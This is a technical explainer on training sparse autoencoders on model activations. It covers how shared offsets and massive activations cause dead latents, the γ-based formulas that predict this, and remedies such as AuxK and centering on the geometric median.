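# Handling outlier dimensions and activation offsets when training sparse autoencoders

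## Sparse autoencoders and the uneven scale of model activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long vector of numbers. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Individual coordinates of the residual stream rarely mean anything on their own. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has coordinates, so it stores them as overlapping directions. To separate these concepts, an SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person could name.

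Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work most easily on vectors that are similar in size and spread around zero in many directions. Activations in trained models often lack these properties, which causes practical problems. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that the same SAE settings work well on one model but leave most of the learned directions unused on another. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that some SAEs with nearly perfect reconstruction scores had missed a third of the variance outside a single direction.

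### The autoencoder and its scores

Write x for an activation vector with d coordinates. An SAE with n hidden units, where n is larger than d, computes

z = S(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The hidden units are called latents. Each row of the encoder matrix W is one latent's encoder direction. Its inner product with x − b, plus that latent's entry in c, gives the latent's pre-activation. The step S then sets most pre-activations to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a latent's decoder direction, usually of length one. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus b. Because b is subtracted before encoding and added back here, the latents only need to represent x − b. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the average of ‖x − x̂‖² small.

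The small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 layers, and its activations have 768 coordinates. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2 had 3,072 latents, of which 64 could be active per token. They trained the SAEs for 20,000 steps on activations from five million tokens of Wikipedia text, and subtracted the mean activation in addition to using a learned bias.

Four versions of S are in common use. TopK sets negative pre-activations to zero and keeps the k largest of the rest for each token. BatchTopK keeps the kB largest values across a batch of B tokens, so a difficult token can use more latents than an easy one. At inference, it instead applies a fixed threshold tracked during training, so that a token's result doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, zeroes values below it and leaves higher values unchanged. ReLU with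 L1 zeroes only negative values, and the loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of all latent values, which pushes weak latents to zero.

TopK limits how many latents can be active but does not penalize the size of their activations. L1 penalizes activations in proportion to their size, which controls the number of active latents only indirectly. Delisle and Tan tuned their L1 penalty on GPT-2 for 64 active latents per token and ended up with 49.

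L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A dead latent never activates on a large evaluation sample. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out examples, having checked that the count of dead latents levels off by that point. Dead latents tend to stay dead because a latent that contributes nothing to the reconstruction receives no gradient on its encoder weights, so it can become active again only if something else in the SAE changes. A dense latent is active on more than 10% of tokens, though the exact cutoff is a convention.

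Reconstruction quality usually appears as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − μ‖²

Here μ is the mean activation vector over all tokens. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than predicting μ every time. The GPT-2 SAEs just described reach 0.0044, or 99.6% of variance explained. Splice cost is the rise in the language model's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. In one such test, Delisle and Tan measured a GPT-2 loss of 3.958 nats per prediction, and the splice added 0.081 nats.

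### A shared offset, a few huge tokens, a dominant direction

Some coordinates of the residual stream, known as outlier dimensions, take values far larger than the others. An outlier dimension may be large on every token, or it may be ordinary on nearly all tokens and enormous on a few, and these two cases need different treatment.

When a coordinate is large on every token, all activations share an offset, the mean vector μ. Simon and colleagues measure the offset's severity by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ is the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations. In AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure, γ is about 15, so the shared offset is about fifteen times larger than the variation between tokens. An offset of that size shifts each latent's pre-activation by a fixed amount on every input, which can leave the latent dead before training starts.

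When a coordinate is extremely large on only a few tokens, those values are called massive activations. They occur at particular positions in a text, very often the first, where many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker.

Two sets of 100 tokens, with two coordinates per token, illustrate how different the two situations are. In set A, the first coordinate is 50 on every token, give or take 1, and the second varies around 0 by about 1. In set B, both coordinates vary around 0 by about 1, except that one token has a first coordinate of 5,000.

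| | Set A: shared offset | Set B: one huge token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean vector μ | (50, 0) | (50, 0) |
| Standard deviations σ | (1, 1) | (497.5, 1) |
| γ | 35 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary token after subtracting μ | near (0, 0) | near (−50, 0) |
| Huge token after subtracting μ | none | near (4,950, 0) |
| Share of variance in the leading direction | about 50% | 99.9996% |

Sets A and B have the same mean. Subtracting it solves the problem in set A but does slight harm in set B, because the 99 tokens that sat around zero now have an offset of −50, while the huge token shrinks by only 1%. A 1% error on the huge token adds 2,500 to the squared-error loss, about twelve times the total variation of the other 99 tokens, so training is likely to fit that token first.

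γ also does not reveal when a few tokens have extreme values. If a fraction p of the tokens has the value s in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, the mean is ps and the standard deviation is s√(p(1 − p)). Their ratio, γ, is √(p/(1 − p)), which does not depend on s. If one token in a hundred has the value s, γ is 0.10.

The last row of the table concerns a separate property, the concentration of variance. It gives w₁, the share of total variance along the first principal component (PC1), which is the direction along which mean-subtracted activations vary most. Huge tokens are one way to get a large w₁. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that they force it, at least for activations before mean subtraction. Let M be the squared norm of the huge token and R the sum of the squared norms of the others. If we project every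 token onto the huge token's direction, the huge token contributes M to the squared total and the others contribute αR, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well they line up with that direction. The direction with the largest share of the total must therefore have a share of at least (M + αR)/(M + R). With 99 ordinary tokens and one that is a hundred times longer, that share is at least 99%, even if α is zero.

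Variance can also concentrate in a few directions without any tokens that have unusually large activation norms. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues rescale all tokens to a common norm before measuring concentration, so a few extreme tokens cannot explain it. Subtracting the mean does not change this kind of imbalance.

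GPT-2's middle layer is a real example of activations with a modest offset but very uneven variance. Simon and colleagues put γ for GPT-2 below 1, measured after normalizing each token. On raw activations γ is lower still, by a factor of 2.5 in the median layer, because high-norm tokens inflate σ more than μ. By this measure the offset should cause little trouble, and SAEs trained on GPT-2 do have almost no dead latents. Yet Delisle and Tan find that PC1 holds about 97% of the variance after they subtract the mean. About 1.4% of tokens have very large norms, and when they left out the first position of every sequence and recomputed the components, PC1's share fell to 3.9%. GPT-2 is therefore effectively a case of set B. An FVU of 0.0044 is not very informative by itself here, since the denominator is almost entirely PC1 variance. Content FVU, which leaves PC1 out of both error and variance,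 is about 0.14 for the same SAEs.

People confuse the offset with the huge tokens partly because the huge tokens shift the mean in their own direction. In set B, the mean points exactly along PC1. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, Delisle and Tan measured a cosine of 0.949 between the mean and PC1. A large mean along an outlier dimension is therefore poor evidence that every token has a large value there.

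### Where massive activations come from

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues found single activation values thousands of times the typical size or more, mostly on the first token and on delimiters such as full stops. These values hardly changed with the input, so they behaved like constants stored in the model's activations. The paper also linked them to attention sinks, which are tokens with little meaning that receive most of the weight from many attention heads.

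Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, later traced the largest coordinates through the Llama and Qwen families block by block, counting each layer as one attention block and one feed-forward block. The values jump in one or two early feed-forward blocks, stay level through the middle of the network, and vanish near the end, when late blocks add the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the jump comes at block 14 and the cancellation at blocks 70 and 72. The values persist in between because the residual stream is a running sum, and the middle blocks add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller in those coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise places the onset of the large values within a single layer, and finds that the direction stays stable afterwards.

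The jump is so sharp because feed-forward blocks in these models multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues show that the output for the few coordinates that spike is close to λ(s·h)², where h is the normalized input, λ is a very large number and s is nearly the same direction for all these coordinates. A token that lines up with s produces large values in all of them together, in nearly fixed proportions, while other tokens produce almost nothing there.

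The first token aligns with s because tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. For that token, the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map, the same in every text, which turns almost any input toward s. When the researchers put each token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, 31,887 out of 32,000 produced massive activations. Full stops and line breaks can align with s in a similar way, because in early heads they attend mostly to themselves.

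It is less certain how much of this carries over to GPT-2, which has an older kind of feed-forward block. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and got peak values of 3,369 with the older design and 3,818 with the newer one. Even models with linear feed-forward blocks, or with none, reached 600 to 700, though the values built up more slowly, over many layers. Spikes can therefore grow without the squaring, but the squaring makes amplification efficient.

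### What the model does with them

Before each block, the model rescales a token's vector to a standard length. If a few coordinates are in the thousands, this shrinks the others to almost nothing. Since the proportions among the spiking coordinates are nearly fixed, all such tokens end up with nearly the same vector, regardless of the original word. An attention head compares the current token's query with a key computed from each earlier token, and it can easily learn to target a nearly constant key. The head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the sink as an approximate "no-op" because the vector a head reads from the BOS token is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. They suggest that this stops tokens from mixing too much in the middle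 layers. Sun and colleagues instead emphasize that sinks bias some heads toward nearby context. The two interpretations are compatible, and neither is settled.

That trained models rely on the spikes is much better established. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B writes to the BOS token, and changed nothing else. The token's norm stayed within twice that of its neighbours, and the share of heads using it as a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. Delisle and Tan intervened at the middle layer instead, overwriting each token's coefficient along PC1 and measuring the loss:

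| Model | Unedited | PC1 set to its mean over all tokens | PC1 set to its mean at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

Flattening PC1 is very damaging, while flattening a random direction in GPT-2 moves the loss only to 3.938. In GPT-2 and Llama, setting PC1 to its average value at each position avoids almost all of the damage. These models need a spike at the right position, but the spike carries almost no information about the text. Qwen recovers only partly, presumably because some of its tokens with huge activations appear at positions that vary from text to text.

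The dependence begins early in the network. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part from the output of one early feed-forward block in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.600 to 10.910. Restoring the original coefficient at the middle layer only lowered it to 10.819, because the edit had already disrupted the layers in between. The same edit to either of the two GPT-2 blocks that contribute most to PC1 did no harm, so GPT-2's spike may not depend on any single block.

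Massive activations are not necessary for language modelling. Sun and colleagues added a second normalization step at the output of each block in one of the models they trained from scratch. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) went from 10.1 to 9.8, and attention sinks were about as common as before. In the Llama 3 experiment, by contrast, the sinks disappeared along with the spike. This is probably because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues edited a finished model that had learned to use spikes to form its sinks, whereas a model that never has spikes during training learns another way to mark the first token. Most open models still use the standard normalization arrangement, though, so an SAE spliced into one of them has to reproduce the spikes.

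## How a constant offset leaves latents dead

A shared offset leaves latents dead before the first training step, whereas massive activations matter most during training and when the SAE replaces activations in the model. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of the same size and sparsity on language, image, protein and DNA models, and the share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. For every language model they found a setting with no dead latents, while for many protein and image models even the best setting left most latents dead. Layers of a single model differed just as much. In ESM3, a protein model, more than 80% of latents died in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones. Most latents in the affected layers were already dead at initialization, although the researchers had expected large coordinates to distort the gradients and slowly break the encoder.

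OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes the same pattern in TopK SAEs for Bird-MAE, a model of birdsong recordings. About 80% of the latents were dead from the start of training. One of the model's 1,024 coordinates ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625 over 300,000 tokens, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10.

### A fixed shift and a varying signal

When training begins, the biases b and c are normally zero, so the pre-activation of latent i is just the inner product of its encoder direction wᵢ with the activation x. Writing x as μ + (x − μ) splits it in two:

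zᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The first term, the shift, is the same for every token. The second, the signal, depends on the token.

Suppose one coordinate is always close to 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two latents have unit-length encoder directions with weights of 0.01 and −0.01 on the large coordinate, it shifts their pre-activations by about +10 and −10. The other coordinates add variation with a standard deviation of only about 1, so the pre-activation is positive on every token for the first latent and negative on every token for the second. Typical weights are larger than this. In a random unit vector with 768 coordinates, they have a magnitude of about 0.036, which would give a shift of about 36.

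A latent can be dead for two reasons. It is dead by ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every token. It is dead by TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the k largest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs don't fix the number of active latents, but a latent whose pre-activation has a large negative shift is dead in them too.

### The share of latents dead at initialization

Simon and colleagues derive the expected share of dead latents from γ alone. They start from random encoder directions of length one. The inner product of such a direction with any fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance ‖v‖²/d. Applied to μ, this gives the spread of the shifts across latents:

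standard deviation of the shifts = ‖μ‖/√d

For the signal, the relevant vector is x − μ. Its average squared length is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, which is ‖σ‖², so

standard deviation of the signal = ‖σ‖/√d

The ratio of the two is γ. Call the signal's standard deviation r. The shifts then have a standard deviation of γr.

Now take a latent with a negative shift, −t. Its pre-activation is positive only on tokens where the signal exceeds t. For one token the probability of this is 1 − Φ(t/r), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. Over N evaluation tokens, the expected number of such tokens is N(1 − Φ(t/r)). Simon and colleagues treat the latent as dead when this number is below one, which happens when t is greater than Cr, with

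C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

C is roughly the largest signal one should expect among N tokens, in standard deviations. For N = 100,000 it is 4.26. It changes slowly, from 3.72 at 10,000 tokens to 4.75 at a million, so the exact cutoff makes little difference. What remains is the share of latents with a shift below −Cr. Because the shifts have a standard deviation of γr,

share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of coordinates d cancels, so γ is comparable between models of different widths. It also doesn't matter how many coordinates carry the offset, so one coordinate with a mean of 1,000 has the same effect as ten with a mean of 316 each. As γ grows, the share approaches 50%, because only the sign of the shift then matters and a random direction is equally likely to point toward μ or away from it.

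In a TopK SAE, a latent must also be among the k largest on at least one token. When γ is large, the shifts differ between latents by much more than the signal can make up, so nearly the same k latents have the largest pre-activations on every token. The bar for selection is then close to the shift that only k of the n latents exceed. That shift is t_k·γr, where

t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. A latent is never selected if its shift plus the largest signal it is likely to get, Cr, stays below the bar. Dividing by γr gives

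share never selected = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This share includes the latents that are dead under ReLU, since they are never selected either. Setting t_k to zero recovers the ReLU formula. As γ grows, the share approaches 1 − k/n, or 99.2% here, because the k latents best aligned with μ are selected for every input.

For AlphaFold3, with γ at about 15, C/γ is 0.28. The ReLU formula gives Φ(−0.28), or about 39%, and the TopK formula gives Φ(2.13), or about 98%. That leaves some 135 live latents out of 8,192, and 64 of them are active on any one token. Simon and colleagues observed about 98% dead at initialization, and list 99.0% in a table covering all their models. The match is good, but it isn't a demanding test, because at this SAE size the formula barely changes once γ is above 8:

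| γ | Dead by ReLU | Never selected by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

The ranges reported for Bird-MAE imply a γ of at least about 3. At that γ, an SAE of this size would start with at least 84% of its latents dead. This is close to the 80% that OSU NLP Group saw, though their SAE may have had a different k and n.

The TopK formula is less accurate when γ is below about 3. The signal then noticeably widens the spread of pre-activations on each token, which raises the pre-activation a latent needs to be selected, so the formula probably predicts too few dead latents.

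### How well γ predicts death in practice

The derivation assumes that the encoder directions start out random, that the evaluation tokens are roughly independent, and that the latents' signals are roughly normal with similar spreads. The spreads are not similar when a few directions hold nearly all the variance. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) identifies such low-rank activations as a separate cause of dead latents.

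Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on artificial data, where they could set γ directly. Each data point was a sum of five directions drawn from a fixed set of 100, plus a constant offset in one coordinate. Every increase in the offset produced more dead latents. They then kept the offset fixed and changed the spread of the data, and the death rates followed the same curves. This supports the claim that the death rate depends on the ratio of offset to spread, not on either alone. The pattern held for SAEs with 10 to 100 times as many latents as input coordinates, and for values of k from 5 to 100.

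The test on real activations compared γ with the initial death rate in 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents dead by ReLU and 0.89 for latents dead by TopK, where 1 would mean that ordering the layers by γ also orders them exactly by death rate. These correlations are strong for a quantity with no fitted parameters. Still, neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations, so the sample is effectively smaller than 454. The correlations also don't measure how accurate the predicted percentages are.

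The researchers scaled every token to the same norm before computing these figures because token norms don't affect which latents start out dead. With zero biases, multiplying a token by a positive number multiplies all its pre-activations by that number, which changes neither their signs nor their order. Uneven norms do lower γ, as in GPT-2, and the effect is largest in image models. In DINOv3-7B, scaling the tokens raised γ by a factor of 5.3 in the median layer and 16.9 in the most extreme one. In ESM3, where tokens have similar norms, the median factor was only 1.1. Without the scaling, DINOv3-7B layers with a higher γ had *fewer* dead latents (rank correlation −0.61), because the layers with the worst offsets also had the most uneven norms. The SAEs still train on the unscaled activations.

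The ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents in some layers because real signals can have heavy tails, with more extreme values than a normal distribution. In layer 8 of ESM3, where signals are close to normal, the largest of 100,000 signals for one random direction was 4.5 standard deviations, near the expected 4.3. In layer 29, the median maximum over 5,000 random directions was 8.0. A latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations would be dead under the formula, but in layer 29 it is active on a few tokens. At a γ of 10, replacing 4.26 with 8 in the formula lowers the predicted share of dead latents from 33% to 21%. This drop is in line with the observed gap of 5 to 15% in the affected layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M, another protein model. Many of the latents that stay active because of heavy tails are active on very few tokens, so they may add little to the SAE.

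Heavy tails are easy to detect in advance. Simon and colleagues use excess kurtosis, a standard measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution. Its average over the coordinates predicts the tail weight of random projections with a correlation of 0.97. They consider the ReLU formula a close approximation when excess kurtosis is below about 0.3, and an upper bound otherwise.

### Why training repairs the damage slowly

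Training solves this problem by adjusting the SAE's bias b to absorb the offset, but often too slowly to be useful. A dead latent gets no gradient, so it can become active again only when something else in the SAE changes.

A latent that is dead by TopK can revive when the pre-activations of the active latents fall, while one that is dead by ReLU can revive when b changes. Once b is no longer zero, the shift is wᵢ·(μ − b), which shrinks as b approaches μ. Simon and colleagues separated the two processes on artificial data with γ = 20. Latents that were dead by TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, even with b fixed. The number of latents dead by ReLU fell slowly over the remaining 1.8 million steps and did not reach zero. With b fixed, those latents never revived.

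The early revival happens because the latents best aligned with the mean μ, which are active on every token, learn to reconstruct it first. Their decoder directions have length one, so their activations have to grow in proportion to ‖μ‖, which raises the selection threshold. Once these latents reconstruct nearly all of μ, their activations shrink. The threshold then drops sharply, and latents that had never been selected begin to activate.

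The same drop also pushes some active latents below zero on every token, which makes them dead by ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death, and it gets worse as γ rises. At γ = 14, the share of latents dead by TopK fell by 52 percentage points during the drop, while the share dead by ReLU rose by 15. At γ = 30, the first share fell by 32 points and the second rose by 31, so the total share of dead latents hardly changed, although many latents had switched groups. The same exchange happened at layer 37 of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the share dead by TopK fell by 79 points and the share dead by ReLU rose by 76.

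How much of the damage training undoes therefore depends heavily on γ. On the artificial data, the results were:

| γ | Share of μ that b has learned | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% after 200,000 steps | recovery within a few hundred thousand steps |
| about 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps | some still dead by ReLU after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50–70% after 2 million steps | 75–90% still dead after 2 million steps |

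When the offset is large, learning half of the mean reduces the predicted share of dead latents by much less than half. If b has learned a fraction f of μ, the remaining offset has a severity of (1 − f)γ. The ReLU formula still applies to latents that have been dead since initialization, because their encoder directions have not moved. At γ = 20, learning 90% of μ lowers the severity to 2, and the predicted share of these latents falls from 42% to about 2%. At γ = 30, learning 60% of μ lowers the severity only to 12, and the predicted share falls from 44% to 36%. Collateral deaths presumably account for much of the rest of the 75–90%.

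The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, the gradient of an encoder weight contains the input as a factor, so it grows with the offset, while the gradient of a bias does not. Second, a small change in a weight that multiplies a coordinate of 1,000 has a large effect, whereas the bias has to move the full 1,000. Simon and colleagues confirmed this with an optimizer that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. Latents captured the mean within a few thousand steps, whatever its size. After a million steps, the bias had learned about 60% of the mean when ‖μ‖ was 10 and almost none of it when ‖μ‖ was 200.

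The other reason is that once the latents reconstruct μ, little error remains to push b toward μ. When the researchers froze all the latents in a run with γ = 20, b learned about 99% of the mean within 120,000 steps. When the latents trained as usual, b had learned only about 87% after a million steps.

Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both SAEs start with about 98% of latents dead. But ‖μ‖ is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, against 83% for ESM3. (Elsewhere in the paper, Simon and colleagues give 72% for AlphaFold3 after training. They don't explain the difference, which may come from the length of training or the learning rate.)

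By a rough estimate, b moves too slowly during training to reach a mean of that size. Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. At a rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried on real activations, each coordinate of b can move by about 100 in 100,000 steps. If a few coordinates hold most of an offset of 80,000, b can cover only a fraction of a percent of it. Measurements were similar in AlphaFold3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and ESM3, where b had reached less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

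Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues noted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that the learning rate of b should in theory grow in proportion to the norm of the data, but they found that a very wide range of values worked about equally well in practice. This is probably because they scaled all inputs to length one and started b at the geometric median of the data, a robust kind of average, so b did not have to move far.

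### What the auxiliary loss fixes

The best-known remedy for dead latents is AuxK, an extra loss term that Gao and colleagues introduced to give them a gradient. During training, it treats a latent as dead if it has not been active for some number of tokens, typically 10 million. The method takes the error of the normal reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and reconstructs it from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them. If ê is this second reconstruction, the training loss becomes

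‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually set to 1/32. The extra term adds about 10% to the computing cost.

AuxK works well on many models. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. When they used AuxK and initialized each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) also reports success with AuxK in SAEs for Gemini text embeddings, vectors that represent whole passages for search. With 64 active latents per embedding, AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216.

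The AuxK term cannot directly help a latent that is dead by ReLU, however, because the usual implementation sets negative pre-activations to zero before computing ê. Such a latent contributes nothing to ê, so it gets no gradient from this term either. AuxK might still help indirectly through the shared bias b. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) points out that the gradients of its AuxK term reach b as well as the selected dead latents, and that a change in b can alter every latent's pre-activation. But when Simon and colleagues trained with and without AuxK at five values of γ from 8 to 50, b approached the mean at nearly the same speed in both cases.

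They did find that AuxK reduces the number of latents dead by ReLU, and they attributed this to AuxK preventing collateral death. Latents that are dead by TopK have positive pre-activations on some tokens, so AuxK can train them and keep those pre-activations above zero when the selection threshold falls. AuxK prevented nearly all collateral deaths up to a γ of about 20, but failed to prevent them from about 25 and made almost no difference at 30. By then, most of the latents dead by ReLU had also been dead since initialization, and AuxK does not train those.

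On real models, AuxK often helps only partly. In layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, it reduced the share of dead latents at the end of training from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off. In the worst models, it left at least 75% dead. Results on artificial data with γ = 40 were mixed. In one experiment, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to zero after about 800,000 steps. In another, which used SAEs with 8,192 latents, more than 84% were dead with AuxK at every learning rate except the highest. Latents can therefore recover with AuxK even when γ is large, but recovery depends on the training settings and can be very slow.

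Ghost gradients, an older method that also sends an artificial gradient to inactive latents, did not fix deaths from an offset either. Simon and colleagues suspect this is because the size of that gradient depends on the exponential of the pre-activation, which is tiny when the pre-activation is far below zero.

Some latents die for reasons unrelated to the offset. A strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of latents in an SAE for Stable Diffusion 3.5 that had started with none dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found that dead latents increased in BatchTopK SAEs with only 15 active latents per input, even with an auxiliary loss. Those latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, which *SynthSAEBench* interprets as a sign of a poor local minimum. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the SAE during training and reduces dead latents to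 nearly zero without an auxiliary loss. It tested this on two language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, but not on the protein and image models where offsets do the most harm. For those models, setting b to the mean before training is more direct because it makes the shift zero from the first step.

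## Subtracting the mean

With the offset present, a latent can start out dead merely because its encoder direction points away from μ. Researchers prevent this by subtracting a stored mean from every activation, initializing the SAE's shared bias b at the center of the data, or setting each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires at a chosen rate.

### Where the correction goes

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trains an SAE on activations from an aircraft image classifier. Sharma computed the mean μ of the training activations once and subtracted it during training, evaluation and later experiments that switched latents off. Anyone who uses such an SAE has to subtract the same vector, because otherwise the pre-activation of each latent i shifts by wᵢ·μ, where wᵢ is the latent's encoder weight vector.

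Starting b at the mean μ is equivalent to subtracting μ from the activations. Suppose an SAE takes x − μ as input and has bias b′. Its pre-activations are W(x − μ − b′) + c, and its reconstruction, with the mean added back, is Dz + b′ + μ. An SAE that takes x as input and has bias b = μ + b′ computes the same values, so starting b at μ is the same as starting b′ at zero. The two also train alike, because the loss has the same gradient with respect to b and b′, and Adam computes its updates from gradients alone. Simon and colleagues put the center into b because it then adds no computation at run time.

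Small differences can still arise. Weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, would pull b away from the mean but b′ toward it. Rounding also matters when the offset is very large. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 80,000 are about 0.008 apart, so an update of 0.001 to a coordinate of b at that value has no effect, while the same update to b′ does. Whether the bias is trained matters more, because a trained b can move away from μ and bring back the shift wᵢ·(μ − b), while a frozen center stays fixed.

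Some SAEs have no shared bias in the encoder, only the encoder biases c. They can also start from the same function, with cᵢ = −wᵢ·μ and the decoder's bias at μ, but they train differently because the encoder weights still multiply the full activation. Each small change in the weight on a large coordinate therefore shifts the pre-activation on every token, and cᵢ must change to compensate.

The target-rate method also works through c. It comes from the January 2025 issue of *Circuits Updates*, informal research notes by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used a sample of the data to set each cᵢ so that its latent is active on a fraction 10,000/n of inputs, where n is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are then active on each input when training starts. The fraction is 10% with 100,000 latents but would exceed 100% with 8,192, so the rule only makes sense for large SAEs.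 The chosen cᵢ cancels wᵢ·μ whatever its size, but the decoder's bias still starts at zero, so the latents have to reconstruct the offset at first.

### The mean or the geometric median

The arithmetic mean is the point with the smallest total *squared* distance to the tokens. The geometric median is the point m with the smallest total distance:

minimize Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − m‖

A token's pull on the mean is proportional to its distance, while its pull on the geometric median is the same at any distance. In set B, where 99 tokens lie around zero and one has a first coordinate of 5,000, that one token moves the mean by 50 and the geometric median by about 0.02. Even if almost half of the tokens had arbitrary values, they could move the geometric median only a bounded distance.

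The geometric median has no closed-form solution, but Weiszfeld's algorithm can find it. The algorithm starts from a guess, averages the tokens with weights inversely proportional to their distance from that guess, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Simon and colleagues ran the algorithm on 500 tokens per model.

For 15 of their 19 models, the two centers nearly coincide. The other four are two versions of the image model DINOv3 and two of ModernBERT, a language model that encodes text. In these, a few tokens with extreme norms make the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of the four they also turn it well away from the typical token, with cosines between the two centers of 0.29 to 0.72. The table gives the share of latents dead at initialization in the layer of each model where the choice of center matters most:

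| Model and layer | No centering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of these layers, subtracting the mean is worse than doing nothing because, as in set B, it gives the ordinary tokens a larger offset than before. These layers were selected as worst cases, but they show that a practitioner who centers on the mean should first check for extreme norms. Trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, and the median of each coordinate did about as well as the geometric median. Simon and colleagues preferred the geometric median partly because it doesn't require choosing how much to trim.

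A robust center does nothing about the huge tokens themselves, whose squared errors can still dominate the training loss.

### What centering achieved

Simon and colleagues call their method mean-centering, although by default they initialize b to the geometric median. Without any auxiliary loss, it cut the share of latents dead at initialization from 83% to almost zero for ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, the share stayed near zero throughout training, whereas AuxK had left about 25% dead at the end. The share hardly changed for GPT-2 and Pythia, whose offsets are small. Of the middle layers they tested, one per model, only Evo1's kept many dead latents, because its variance is concentrated in so few directions.

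Centering also helps SAEs that don't use TopK. With JumpReLU, centering reduced the share of dead latents from 62.8% to zero on the image model DINOv2-L and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On AlphaFold3, a centered JumpReLU SAE also had no dead latents, but its L0 (the number of latents active per token) was more than 640, against a target of 64. A count of dead latents is therefore not very informative without L0.

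More live latents are only useful if they represent something. On artificial data, where the true directions are known, Simon and colleagues matched each true direction to the most similar decoder direction and averaged the cosine similarities. At a γ of 40, the average was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without, and centering cut the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten. In a separate test with 8,192 latents, centering kept the share of dead latents below 6% across a 100-fold range of learning rates.

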